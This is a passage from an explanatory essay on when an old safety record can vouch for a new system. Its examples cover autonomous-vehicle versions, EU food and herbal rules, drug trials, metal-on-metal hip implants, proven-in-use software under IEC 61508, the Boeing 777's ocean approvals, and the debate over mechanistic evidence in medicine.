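The assessor's confidence in B is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. With a no-worse-than belief of 80 per cent, the starting weights are 70, 10 and 20 per cent. A's 69 million miles cut the second weight by about half, because if both versions were bad, A would probably have killed someone by then. The third weight stays the same, because an almost perfect A would have driven those miles without a death however bad B is. Only B's own miles can reduce it. After A's miles alone, confidence in B is about 74 per cent when the no-worse-than belief is 80 per cent, and about 94 per cent when it is 99 per cent.

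The table shows how many million fatality-free miles B needs for 95 per cent confidence. Solving the formula exactly gives 177 million miles for the case that Zhao and colleagues put at around 170 million.

| Fatality-free miles already driven by A | Certain that B is no worse | 99% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 79 | 194 |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 | 177 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 |
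| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 | 359 |

At 99 per cent, A's first 69 million miles reduce the miles B needs by 60 million. At 80 per cent, the reduction is only 17 million. A new car needs only 69 million miles if the assessor has a 90 per cent prior belief in its design, so an assessor might ask why B should not start afresh. Zhao and colleagues reply that the assessor held that belief about A, not B. The two stated beliefs guarantee only a 70 per cent chance that B meets the goal. An assessor with direct grounds for 90 per cent confidence in B's design could use those instead.

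In the lower rows, a better record for A eventually makes B's task harder, which Zhao and colleagues call the "too good to be true" case. A car that just meets the design goal kills someone about once in 9 billion miles, so it would have only about an 11 per cent chance of driving 20 billion miles without a death. An almost perfect car could do so easily. A long clean record therefore makes it more likely that A is almost perfect, and in the least favourable case, B is bad when A is almost perfect. Eventually, every 99 clean miles that A drives add about one mile to the distance B needs to drive.

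Part of this effect arises because the assessor fixes the 80 per cent belief in advance, whatever A turns out to be like, even though a new version can more easily match a mediocre predecessor than a superb one. But the effect is also partly reasonable, because an extraordinary record may be due to something particular to A, and the record does not show that B has kept it.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao added a direct belief about the new setting. In their example, the car and the city stay the same and only the season changes, from autumn and winter to spring and summer. Difficult driving scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, fall from 14 per cent of the total to 9 per cent, so the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. The assessor is also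 80 per cent sure, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 in the new season.

In this example, 1,000 scenarios without failure in the old season replaced about 120 in the new one, a ratio of roughly eight to one. As old scenarios accumulated, confidence from the old record levelled off at a value set by the assessor's stated beliefs. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, and other starting beliefs would give a different ratio, so eight to one is only an illustration. Still, the old evidence lost most of its value even though the car had not changed and the new season was probably easier.

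Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that assessors tend to either accept the whole of an old record or discard it. The calculations support giving the old record partial credit, but only given the belief that the new system is no worse than A. More miles driven by A cannot justify that belief, because A's record contains no information about what changed. The belief has to come from comparing the two systems, which provides the kind of knowledge that Norton and Steel describe.

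### What the two systems must share

A comparison of the old and new systems has to cover how each can fail, the conditions it operates in and its safeguards. The Ariane 5 engineers overlooked a difference in operating conditions, and the Therac-25's designers removed safeguards that had been preventing more accidents than they knew.

Failure modes are the hardest to compare, because a new underlying technology can fail in new ways. Conventional steering fails when metal parts wear, loosen or break. Steer-by-wire can also fail because of a software error, which no amount of driving with a metal shaft could have revealed. The question of whether a safety record carries over also arises when regulators clear hip implants because they resemble older ones, or when a developer replaces one AI model with the next.

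It also helps to know both how often the old system failed and in what ways. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that a record that doesn't distinguish these two types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. The distinction probably matters more when the system moves to a new setting. For example, if a monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, moving it to a city with twice as many hazards might double its failure rate if all four failures were missed hazards, but might not if they were all needless interventions.

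A safety record carries over to new operating conditions only if the quantities that can cause a failure stay within the range the record covers. Identifying those quantities requires understanding the mechanism. On Ariane 5 the one that mattered was horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds, which nobody would have picked out of a general list of differences without following the calculation. The Inquiry Board thought that the makers of every critical device should have to state its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. How often conditions occur also matters, since two drives in snow are little evidence that a car is safe in snow.

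Safeguards include people and procedures as well as hardware. The old accident rate applies to the new system only if any operators, maintenance crews or backup systems that caught some of the old system's errors are still there and catch the new system's errors just as well. Logging how often they step in is worthwhile because it shows how much of the safety comes from them.

Small changes make all three comparisons easier. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust in ordinary machines by redesigning one weak part at a time and keeping each version in service long enough to establish its own record. Even this approach can go wrong, because strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part that was not built for it. In some large programs, reliability stops improving after a long series of repairs, and the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. An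 assessor needs an unusually good reason to claim 99 per cent confidence that a new version of such a program is no worse than the last.

A difference on one of the three points shows what needs testing, and the old record still has some use. Ariane 5 needed a ground test of one unit with the new trajectory, which the Board said was feasible. A car with steer-by-wire still has tyres, wheels and suspension like those of other cars. Their long record carries over if the new system loads them in the same way, but the record of the steering shaft does not.

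## How do regulators weigh a record against an explanation?

An engineer comparing two systems can decide how much credit an old record deserves in that one case, but regulators have to decide in advance and apply the same rule to every applicant. Their rules therefore set how much laboratory work a given number of years or hours of use can replace, and that amount differs widely from rule to rule.

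| What needs approval | Record required | Evidence about how it works | What triggers a fresh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional food new to the EU | 25 years in the ordinary diet of many people in a country outside the EU | Composition and production | A reasoned safety objection within four months |
| Traditional herbal medicine in the EU | 30 years of medicinal use, normally 15 of them in the EU | An expert's review of the safety literature | A use outside the tradition, or a safety concern |
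| New medicine for long-term use | Trials in patients, with about 1,500 people exposed | Animal studies and how the body handles the drug | A new use, dose or group of patients |
| Medical device cleared in the US as equivalent to an older one | Usually none of its own | Comparison with the older device, often with bench tests | A change that could significantly affect safety |
| Existing software under the standard IEC 61508 | 3 million or 30 million failure-free hours, depending on the safety level | Analysis of every difference in use | A new version or new conditions |
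| Twin-engine airliner on long ocean routes | 250,000 engine-hours, or none if design analysis and tests replace them | Causes of past engine shutdowns, and their remedies | Too many engine shutdowns |

### Foods and herbal remedies

EU law treats a food as novel if people in the Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. *Novel foods, food enzymes, and food additives derived from food by-products* (Precup, Marini and colleagues, 2024) lists what an applicant normally has to supply, including data on production, composition, likely intake, toxicity and allergies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then has nine months to give an opinion.

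Regulation 2015/2283 offers a shorter route to authorisation for traditional foods from other countries. The applicant sends the European Commission a notification with evidence of 25 years of safe use. If neither EFSA nor a member state raises a reasoned safety objection within four months, the Commission has to authorise the food. The first food authorised this way, in 2018, was fonio, a West African grain.

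The rationale is that people who eat a food every day have already tested it in realistic amounts. But a cancer that develops slowly could still go unnoticed, and the regulation does not require anyone to have measured cancer rates.

EFSA has acknowledged that it has no agreed way to weigh a history of safe use against toxicity data. Its scientific committee noted in *Priority topics for the development of risk assessment guidance* (2016) that EFSA uses such histories to reduce the toxicity data it requires for enzymes, flavourings and microorganisms, but had developed these approaches independently of one another. The committee recommended common criteria and a common view of how much weight a history should carry.

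A record of safe use as food is even weaker evidence when the product becomes a medicine. *Live Biotherapeutic Products, A Road Map for Safety Assessment* (Rouanet, Bolca and colleagues, 2020) considers bacteria that people have long eaten and that companies now want to give to patients. European food companies generally do not have to monitor their products for side effects after sale, so harm to sick people who ate the bacteria may have gone unrecorded. The paper accepts the history as supporting evidence but calls for separate study of the risks to the patients who will receive the product.

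The EU's separate rule for herbal medicines, Directive 2004/24/EC, lets a company register a remedy without clinical trials if people have used it medicinally for 30 years, including 15 in the EU. The remedy has to be suitable for use without a doctor's supervision, and its label has to say that the claimed benefit rests on long use alone. Thirty years of use may not reveal harm, since people used harmful remedies containing aristolochic acid for 2,500 years, so the directive also lets authorities demand further safety data and refuse anything harmful. In practice, the European Medicines Agency's herbal committee looks for laboratory tests of damage to genes, the kind of harm users are least likely to notice, before it adds a preparation to the EU's list.

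Some scientists object that the rule lets companies sell remedies as medicines without showing that they work. Suppliers of Chinese and Indian remedies object to the requirement of 15 years' use in the EU, which can exclude a product with a much longer history elsewhere. That requirement has some justification, since European doctors and regulators are better placed to notice and report harm in Europe. However, a member state can refer a remedy with a shorter European history to the committee.

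### New medicines

A new drug has no record, so its maker has to build one through testing. Aronson and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which researchers test the compound in animals, then in healthy volunteers, then in a small number of patients, and finally in larger trials that measure whether patients benefit. Regulators do not require anyone to know how the drug works, but they always examine how it enters, moves through and leaves the body and how its effects change with concentration. These studies determine the doses used in the larger trials.

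Regulators approve drugs on safety records that are short by engineering standards. Under a 1994 guideline shared by US, European and Japanese regulators, a drug for long-term use in non-life-threatening conditions should normally have been given to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 people has a given harm, the harm's rate is below about 1 in 500 by the 3/n rule. If the harm takes a year to develop and none of the 100 people treated that long has it, the upper bound is only 3 in 100.

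Regulators use animal studies to look for some harms that human trials might miss. A drug that patients will take continuously for six months or more normally goes through long cancer studies in rodents, because no human trial of practical length could rule out a slow-developing cancer. Regulators also continue to collect reports of side effects after approval.

When judging a drug's benefits, US regulators can accept good evidence of how it works in place of a second trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long expected two convincing trials. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the agency's 2023 draft guidance lists evidence about the drug's mechanism as one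 kind. Whether one trial is enough, even with a sound mechanism, depends on what it measures. A single trial of the heartbeat drugs would have revealed their harm if it counted deaths, but would have supported approval if it counted only extra beats.

Aronson and colleagues want regulators to use mechanistic evidence more openly. It already affects decisions about dosage, side effects and which patients resemble those in the trials, but often as an unstated assumption. They recommend giving approval committees a systematic analysis of it alongside the trial results, so that members can challenge it.

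In November 2025, the FDA's leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, described a new "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments made for one patient or very few, after doctors in Philadelphia had treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. The developer has to identify the biological fault, show that the treatment acts on it, know how the disease develops untreated, confirm that the treatment reached its target, and see the patient improve. Success in several consecutive patients can then support approval, with more data collected afterward.

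Approving a treatment on a mechanistic argument and a very small trial is reasonable where a large trial is impossible and the untreated disease is predictable and severe, but it leaves rare and delayed harms almost untested. Even if a harm affected one patient in four, a trial of ten patients would have about a 6 per cent chance of showing no cases.

### Hip implants and the chain of resemblance

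Since 1976, US law has required clinical evidence for the riskiest new medical devices. But a maker can often avoid this requirement by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Under this route, called 510(k), the older device may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older one. Congress wanted to avoid halting the sale of existing devices, and to let competitors copy and improve them without repeating every trial.

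The rule assumes that safety carries over with resemblance. The metal-on-metal hip tested that assumption on tens of thousands of people.

Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic cup. The plastic slowly wears, and the debris can make the surrounding bone dissolve. Engineers had a mechanistic argument for a metal cup, since hard, polished surfaces with a film of fluid between them should wear very little. The ball could also be larger, which makes it less likely to slip out. In the mid-2000s the FDA cleared a hip with a metal cup under 510(k), the ASR XL from Johnson & Johnson's company DePuy.

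In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a hip implant's claim of equivalence back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Among them were metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. The law required the new hip to resemble devices that had been on the market, but it did not require those devices to have good records.

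A long chain of comparisons is weak even when each comparison is reasonable. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that each device is no worse than the one before it, and the doubts are independent, then after ten comparisons the assessor can be only about 60 per cent sure that no device was worse than its predecessor. Nobody has to compare the last device with the first. A component that was safe in one combination can also be dangerous in another.

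The ASR's cup was unusually shallow. If a surgeon set it at a steep angle, the ball pressed on the rim, the fluid film broke down and the metal surfaces ground together. This released particles of cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue, where they could destroy muscle and bone. Laboratory wear tests of the time generally held the cup at a favourable angle, so they did not reveal the problem, just as the nail test of the 787 battery did not reveal what happened in an aircraft.

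National registries, which record every joint replacement and repeat operation, revealed the problem with DePuy's ASR hip. Australia's registry began reporting an unusually high rate of repeat operations in 2007, and DePuy stopped selling the hip there in 2009. In August 2010 the company recalled the ASR worldwide, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. DePuy cited British registry data showing that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. The figure rose with longer follow-up. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims.

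DePuy also sold a version that capped the patient's own thigh bone and used the same type of cup. US law required clinical evidence for that version, and in 2009 the FDA told the company that its data did not support approval. American surgeons could therefore implant the ASR cup as part of a total hip, which the FDA had cleared because it resembled existing devices, but not as part of the version whose clinical evidence the agency had reviewed.

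Critics had warned about the 510(k) route for years. The US Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the process but in 2016 ended its use for metal-on-metal total hips, whose makers now have to submit clinical evidence. In 2023 the agency proposed guidance that urges makers to choose older devices without known safety problems as their comparators. That would have helped with the ASR, but it would not require anyone to test whether a good comparator's record applies to the new device.

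### Failure-free hours for software

A chemical plant may have an automatic system that opens a valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades such safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Developers normally follow prescribed methods of design and checking. If an existing component wasn't developed this way, they can instead claim that it is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation shows it is reliable enough.

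The standard's advisory annex states how much operation that takes. The table gives the annex's figures for functions that work continuously, as reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The last column converts the hours into calendar time.

| Level | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time needed by 1,000 units running non-stop |
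|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion | 340 years |

These figures come from applying the 3/n rule to the strict end of each band. Using the strict end is partly a convention. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests that a component is allowed only a tenth of the permitted failures because it is one part of a larger safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) applies the rule to the lenient end, which requires a tenth of the hours. The equivalent standard for cars accepts 70 per cent confidence, which cuts the requirement from 30 million hours to 12 million.

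Operating hours are only part of the claim. According to an IEC explanation that the automation company Omron reproduces on its help pages, past conditions have to be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ in any way, the applicant has to show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. A record cannot replace the requirements for backup hardware or for a safe response to a detected fault. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds that users need a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, and records of every revision to a device's built-in software.

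Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, worries about the phrase "sufficiently close". He imagines a temperature sensor with half a million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 1 by his count. Its maker replaces some supporting chips with equivalent ones and sells it to a plant that reaches extreme temperatures every day. The old plants rarely reached them, and shut down when they did, which restarted the software. The new chips report more errors in the heat, the error log fills up, and the sensor fails every two weeks. Every condition was within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could have called the two uses similar.

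*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a case in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No number of hours with a good signal would have revealed the dependence, and the developer's account of the design did not reveal it either.

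Daniels and Tudor reject failure-free operating hours as evidence. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails the next day. They prefer civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, which requires evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked a program and does not assign it a failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood answer that a program's faults are fixed but the moment when an input triggers one is uncertain, so probability still applies. The leap-year example fits either view. The failure-free period included no 29 February, so the effective exposure to that fault was zero.

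Ladkin and Littlewood write that operating history alone rarely gives enough confidence in critical software, and neither does knowledge of its internal workings alone.

A system can be designed so that testing supports trust in one part and verification supports trust in another. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup that only has to bring the plant to a safe state. Realistic testing might show that the main channel fails dangerously about once in 1,000 demands. Nobody could test the backup enough to show that it never fails, but it may be simple enough to verify, leaving perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains any fault. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The assessor then adds the chance of an error common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, which is 1 in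 100,000 in the example. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared error.

The rules have become stricter about software. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification for reusing existing programs, covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. A third edition of the whole standard, IEC 61508, is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a rewritten annex on proven in use among the main changes to Part 7, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026. The committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has one section on when operating history is a guide to future use and another on the difficulties of modelling software statistically.

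### The Boeing 777's first ocean crossings

Aviation regulators decline to give software a failure rate, but they have long used one for engines. From 1953 a US rule kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed. Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines of that time, and the FAA began to allow aircraft that qualified to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, and up to 180 minutes in 1988. To qualify, an engine type normally needed 250,000 hours of service. Approval for 180 minutes also required a rate of no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 engine hours.

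A fleet that just meets this limit would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The limit comes from a calculation about losing both engines. On an eight-hour flight with two engines, the chance of one shutdown is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 50 million.

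Boeing and its first customer, United Airlines, did not want the new 777 to spend its first years on short routes. The FAA agreed to special conditions that accepted other evidence in place of a service record. Boeing and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had to study what had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and show how the new design prevented them. They ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and flew a test aircraft on 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. They also had to trace every fault to its cause and correct it. On 30 May 1995 the FAA approved the 777 for 180-minute routes, and United flew its first passengers eight days later.

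The flight tests were weak statistical evidence. If the 1,000 flights lasted three hours on average, the two engines together ran for 6,000 hours. Engines that shut down at ten times the permitted rate would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of completing the tests without a shutdown. The tests were much better at revealing faults that appear early in an engine's life, and the review of earlier shutdowns covered causes that engineers already knew. The programme could not measure a rate as low as one shutdown in 50,000 hours, so the approval depended on the argument that known causes had been removed and that unknown ones were few.

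European regulators had the same evidence and were less convinced. They approved the 777 for 120 minutes at first and required a year of good service before allowing 180.

The 777 did well in service, though not perfectly. In 1997 British Airways temporarily withdrew its 777s from transatlantic routes because of bearing wear in the gearboxes of their General Electric engines. But nobody on board a 777 died in an accident until 2013, eighteen years after it entered service, when pilots flew a landing approach too low and too slow and crashed in San Francisco.

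In January 2008, both Rolls-Royce engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on the approach to Heathrow. The aircraft landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. Investigators concluded that ice had probably built up in the fuel pipes during a long, cold flight, then broken loose and blocked the fuel supply at a heat exchanger in each engine. Because the failures were not independent, multiplying the probability of each would not give the probability of both. Neither the tests before approval nor more than twelve years of service had revealed the problem. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger.

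Since 2007, FAA regulations have let a manufacturer qualify an aircraft for long routes either with 250,000 engine-hours of service or with design analysis and tests completed before the aircraft carries passengers. A manufacturer that relies on analysis and tests has to keep reporting and correcting faults until the fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours and its engine shutdown rate is within the limit.

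## What should be done when the record and the mechanism disagree?

American and European regulators had the same evidence on the Boeing 777 but set different limits, because they disagreed about how far an argument from design could replace years of service. Doctors and philosophers have similarly debated since the 1990s how much an account of how a treatment works should count when the results in patients are missing or weak, or contradict it.

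### Outcomes above explanations

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, ranks studies by how reliably they show what a treatment does to patients. Randomised trials come first, then studies that compare patients without assigning their treatment. Laboratory studies of mechanisms come at or near the bottom. *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* (Greenhalgh, 2026) traces the ranking to a Canadian task force of 1979.

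The movement was a reaction against decisions based on the authority of senior doctors. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) disagree with the ranking but set out its supporters' reasons in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* A single doctor sees too few patients to notice a small effect, and may credit a treatment with a recovery that would have happened anyway. An expert who reasons from a mechanism may not realise that their account of it is incomplete. Large randomised trials protect against both kinds of mistake.

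The case of infant sleeping positions did much to support this view. Doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back could choke on vomit. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) reports that comparative studies later showed the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths.

If a trial and a mechanism disagree, then, doctors should follow the trial. Supporters of this ranking do not dismiss laboratory research. Berg, Durrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence-based medicine era* that the ranking concerns how directly a study can guide treatment, and that researchers could rarely justify a trial of a new treatment without some theory of why it might work. A very good study of a lower-ranked type can also outweigh a poor trial. Most safety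 records outside medicine are of a lower-ranked type, since nobody randomly assigns drivers or passengers to a technology.

### Requiring both

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that scientists need "the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies" to establish a causal claim (quoted in Andreoletti and Pérez-González, 2024, *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation*). A dependency is a correlation between the supposed cause and its effect. Scientists also have to establish that a mechanism exists, because chance, a badly run study or some third factor can all produce a correlation. If one thing really causes another, some mechanism must connect them, and it must be strong enough to account for the size of the correlation.

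A group of researchers developed this idea into a method called EBM+, in which the plus sign stands for evidence of mechanisms. They don't always require laboratory work, because a good randomised trial makes other explanations of a correlation less likely and so gives indirect evidence that a mechanism exists. Parkkinen and colleagues accept that several large, independent, well-run trials with consistently large effects can be enough, but they think this is rare.

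They reply that in cases like the sleeping babies and the heartbeat drugs, doctors relied on a persuasive story without examining the evidence for each step. For the heartbeat drugs, the weak step was the claim that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

Research on MERS, a severe respiratory disease, shows what a fuller examination would involve. Mycophenolic acid stopped the MERS virus from multiplying in laboratory dishes, and some doctors gave it to patients. But researchers already knew that the drug suppresses the immune system, and infected marmosets later died more often when given it. Aronson, Auker-Howlett and colleagues argue in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020) that anyone who had considered all the drug's known mechanisms together would not have given it to patients. A supporter of the traditional ranking could reply that doctors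 would also have avoided the mistake by waiting for a trial.

EBM+ sets a standard for when scientists have established a causal claim. They usually have not met that standard if the record and the mechanism conflict, and they should look for the reason for the conflict. Regulators often have to decide before anyone finds it.

### The Alzheimer's drug

Sung and Holman (2023) argue in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* that EBM+ might suit some medical decisions but not drug approval, where companies have a strong financial interest in the result. They build on a distinction from Andreoletti and Teira's *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as approving a drug after two successful trials, leaves little to argue about. A standard that requires a judgement on all the evidence takes more resources to apply and gives companies more room to influence the outcome.

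One example is aducanumab, a drug that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers believe help cause the disease. Biogen stopped two trials with nearly 3,300 patients after an interim analysis found that the drug was unlikely to work. The company then re-examined the data and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. It supported its case with an earlier study in which the drug had cleared plaques. The FDA's advisers recommended rejection, with one abstention, but in June 2021 the agency approved the drug on condition that Biogen run another trial.

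Sung and Holman treated the approval as the kind of decision that EBM+ recommends, and expected the drug would eventually have to be withdrawn. They challenged supporters of EBM+ to make predictions about such cases in advance, because each side can explain an outcome once it is known. People have used the heartbeat drugs, for example, to argue for mechanistic evidence, against it, and against the influence of industry.

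Andreoletti and Pérez-González reply that EBM+ would also have rejected aducanumab. Biogen had good evidence that the drug removed plaques, but not that removing plaques slowed the loss of memory and thinking. The FDA's advisers had given this as a reason for their doubts. Biogen later abandoned the drug. In 2022 a trial of a related antibody, lecanemab, did find that it modestly slowed decline, so the claim that removing plaques helps may have been partly right. Neither result shows which method of judging evidence is better, because both sides can say they would have rejected aducanumab.

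Andreoletti and Pérez-González compared how often the FDA withdrew drugs approved with and without its accelerated route. That route, which Biogen used, accepts weaker trials if there is good reason to think that an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, predicts a real benefit. By the end of 2021 the FDA had withdrawn 11 per cent of the 278 drugs approved this way. The figure for 320 drugs approved between 1980 and 1992, before the route existed, was 2.8 per cent. The two rates are hard to compare because the FDA withdraws accelerated drugs mostly when a later trial finds no benefit, and ordinary ones mostly when they cause harm. The accelerated drugs also had weaker trials behind them, so we can't tell from these figures how much the mechanistic evidence helped or hurt.

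Jones and colleagues answer the worry about company influence by pointing out that studies of outcomes and studies of mechanisms tend to go wrong in different ways, so each can expose errors in the other. Assessors can also limit bias by following a fixed procedure. But Jones and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown across a range of cases that EBM+ reaches more reliable conclusions than the traditional ranking.

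### What a study is able to detect

Both sides in this dispute treat outcomes and mechanisms as separate bodies of evidence. In 2026 the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo argued that they are not separate, because researchers rely on beliefs about mechanisms to decide what a study will measure, in whom and when. Greenhalgh supports their argument with the example of a British trial of folic acid.

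The trial, published in 1991, tested whether folic acid prevents defects of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Women took it from before conception until the twelfth week of pregnancy. The neural tube closes by about the 28th day after conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. If the researchers had started treatment at the first antenatal visit, they would have found no benefit however many women they enrolled, and someone who judged the trial only by its size, randomisation and results would have concluded that folic acid doesn't work.

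The same error can make a dangerous product look safe. If a drug damaged the neural tube, a trial that gave it only after the first antenatal visit would find no such damage, because the tube would already have closed. The trial's effective exposure to that harm would be zero, but only someone who knew when the neural tube closes could tell.

Illari and Russo use vitamin D as an example. Large recent trials have found little benefit from supplements, but most of their participants already had enough vitamin D. The results are good evidence against the idea that supplements help everyone a little, but the trials could not have detected much if supplements help only people who are short of vitamin D.

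Greenhalgh sees a gap in this approach. Medicine has detailed methods for judging trials but nothing comparable for choosing between two plausible accounts of a mechanism. Without a way to compare the accounts, assessors who have to use mechanistic evidence may adopt whichever one is more familiar.

### A conflict worked through

Bayes' rule can combine a mechanistic argument with a record, provided that the assessor also estimates how likely the record would be to show harm if the technology were harmful. Suppose a mechanistic argument gives a 20 per cent chance that a product causes serious harm in one use in 1,000, and an 80 per cent chance that it is harmless. People then use it 3,000 times and nobody sees any harm.

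Suppose that, of 1,000 products in this position, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless. Researchers watch every use for long enough that a harmful product has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. About 10 of the harmful products and all 800 harmless ones will then have clean records, so a product with a clean record has a 10 in 810 chance of being harmful, or about 1 per cent.

If the harm takes years to develop and researchers watched only 300 of the uses for that long, a harmful product has a 74 per cent chance of a clean record, so about 148 of the 200 pass. The chance that a product with a clean record is harmful is then 148 in 948, or about 16 per cent, only slightly below the assessor's initial estimate of 20 per cent.

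| Uses watched for long enough | Chance of a clean record if the product is harmful | Chance that the product is harmful, given a clean record | Average risk per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300 | 74% | 16% | 1 in 6,400 |
| Either 300 or 3,000, with even odds | 40% | 9% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1% | 1 in 81,000 |

Someone who strictly followed the traditional ranking would ignore the mechanistic argument and treat the product as safe in every row with a record. That is nearly right when researchers watched all 3,000 uses, but badly wrong when they watched only 300. Someone who trusted only the mechanism would stay at 20 per cent, which is nearly right when researchers watched 300 uses but badly wrong when they watched all 3,000.

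In the third row, the assessor doesn't know how quickly the harm would appear. Of the 79 harmful products that pass, about 74 cause slow harm. Another short trial would therefore do little to reduce the doubt, and the assessor should follow the existing users for longer.

The calculation needs an estimate of how common the harm would be, and mechanistic arguments often don't supply one. If the harm affected one use in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, even 3,000 fully watched uses would leave the chance that the technology causes the harm at about 16 per cent.

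The conflict can also run the other way, when people report harm from something that its makers believe cannot cause it. In this simple example, one injury known to come from the product would prove the makers wrong. In practice, injuries can have other causes, so assessors need a comparison group to tell whether there are more than expected. But an argument that the harm is impossible should not stop them from looking, as it did at the hospital in Yakima, where staff did not believe that the Therac-25 could have burned their patient.

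### Acting on weaker evidence of harm

The philosopher Barbara Osimani argues that assessors should not demand the same kind of proof for harm as for benefit. According to her paper *Safety vs. efficacy assessment of pharmaceuticals*, statisticians designed the usual tests to prevent false positives, in which a drug trial shows an effect that isn't there. For safety, the greater worry is a false negative, a real harm that the test misses. Evidence of a drug's risks also accumulates gradually from many sources, few of which would meet the standard for a trial. She therefore prefers methods that combine all this evidence into a probability.

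Mechanistic arguments are also better at showing danger than safety, because one open route to harm is enough to show danger, as it was with CFCs. Andreoletti and Pérez-González cite an analysis that similarly concludes that evidence of mechanisms is more reliable for confirming a drug's side effect than for ruling one out.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer already works roughly this way. It can place a substance in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", on limited evidence from people if there is also sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence of a mechanism. Sufficient evidence from people is enough without evidence of a mechanism. Critics say the agency's methods tend to produce false alarms, but Jones and colleagues cite a reply that it has classified the great majority of the substances it has evaluated as neither established nor probable causes of cancer.

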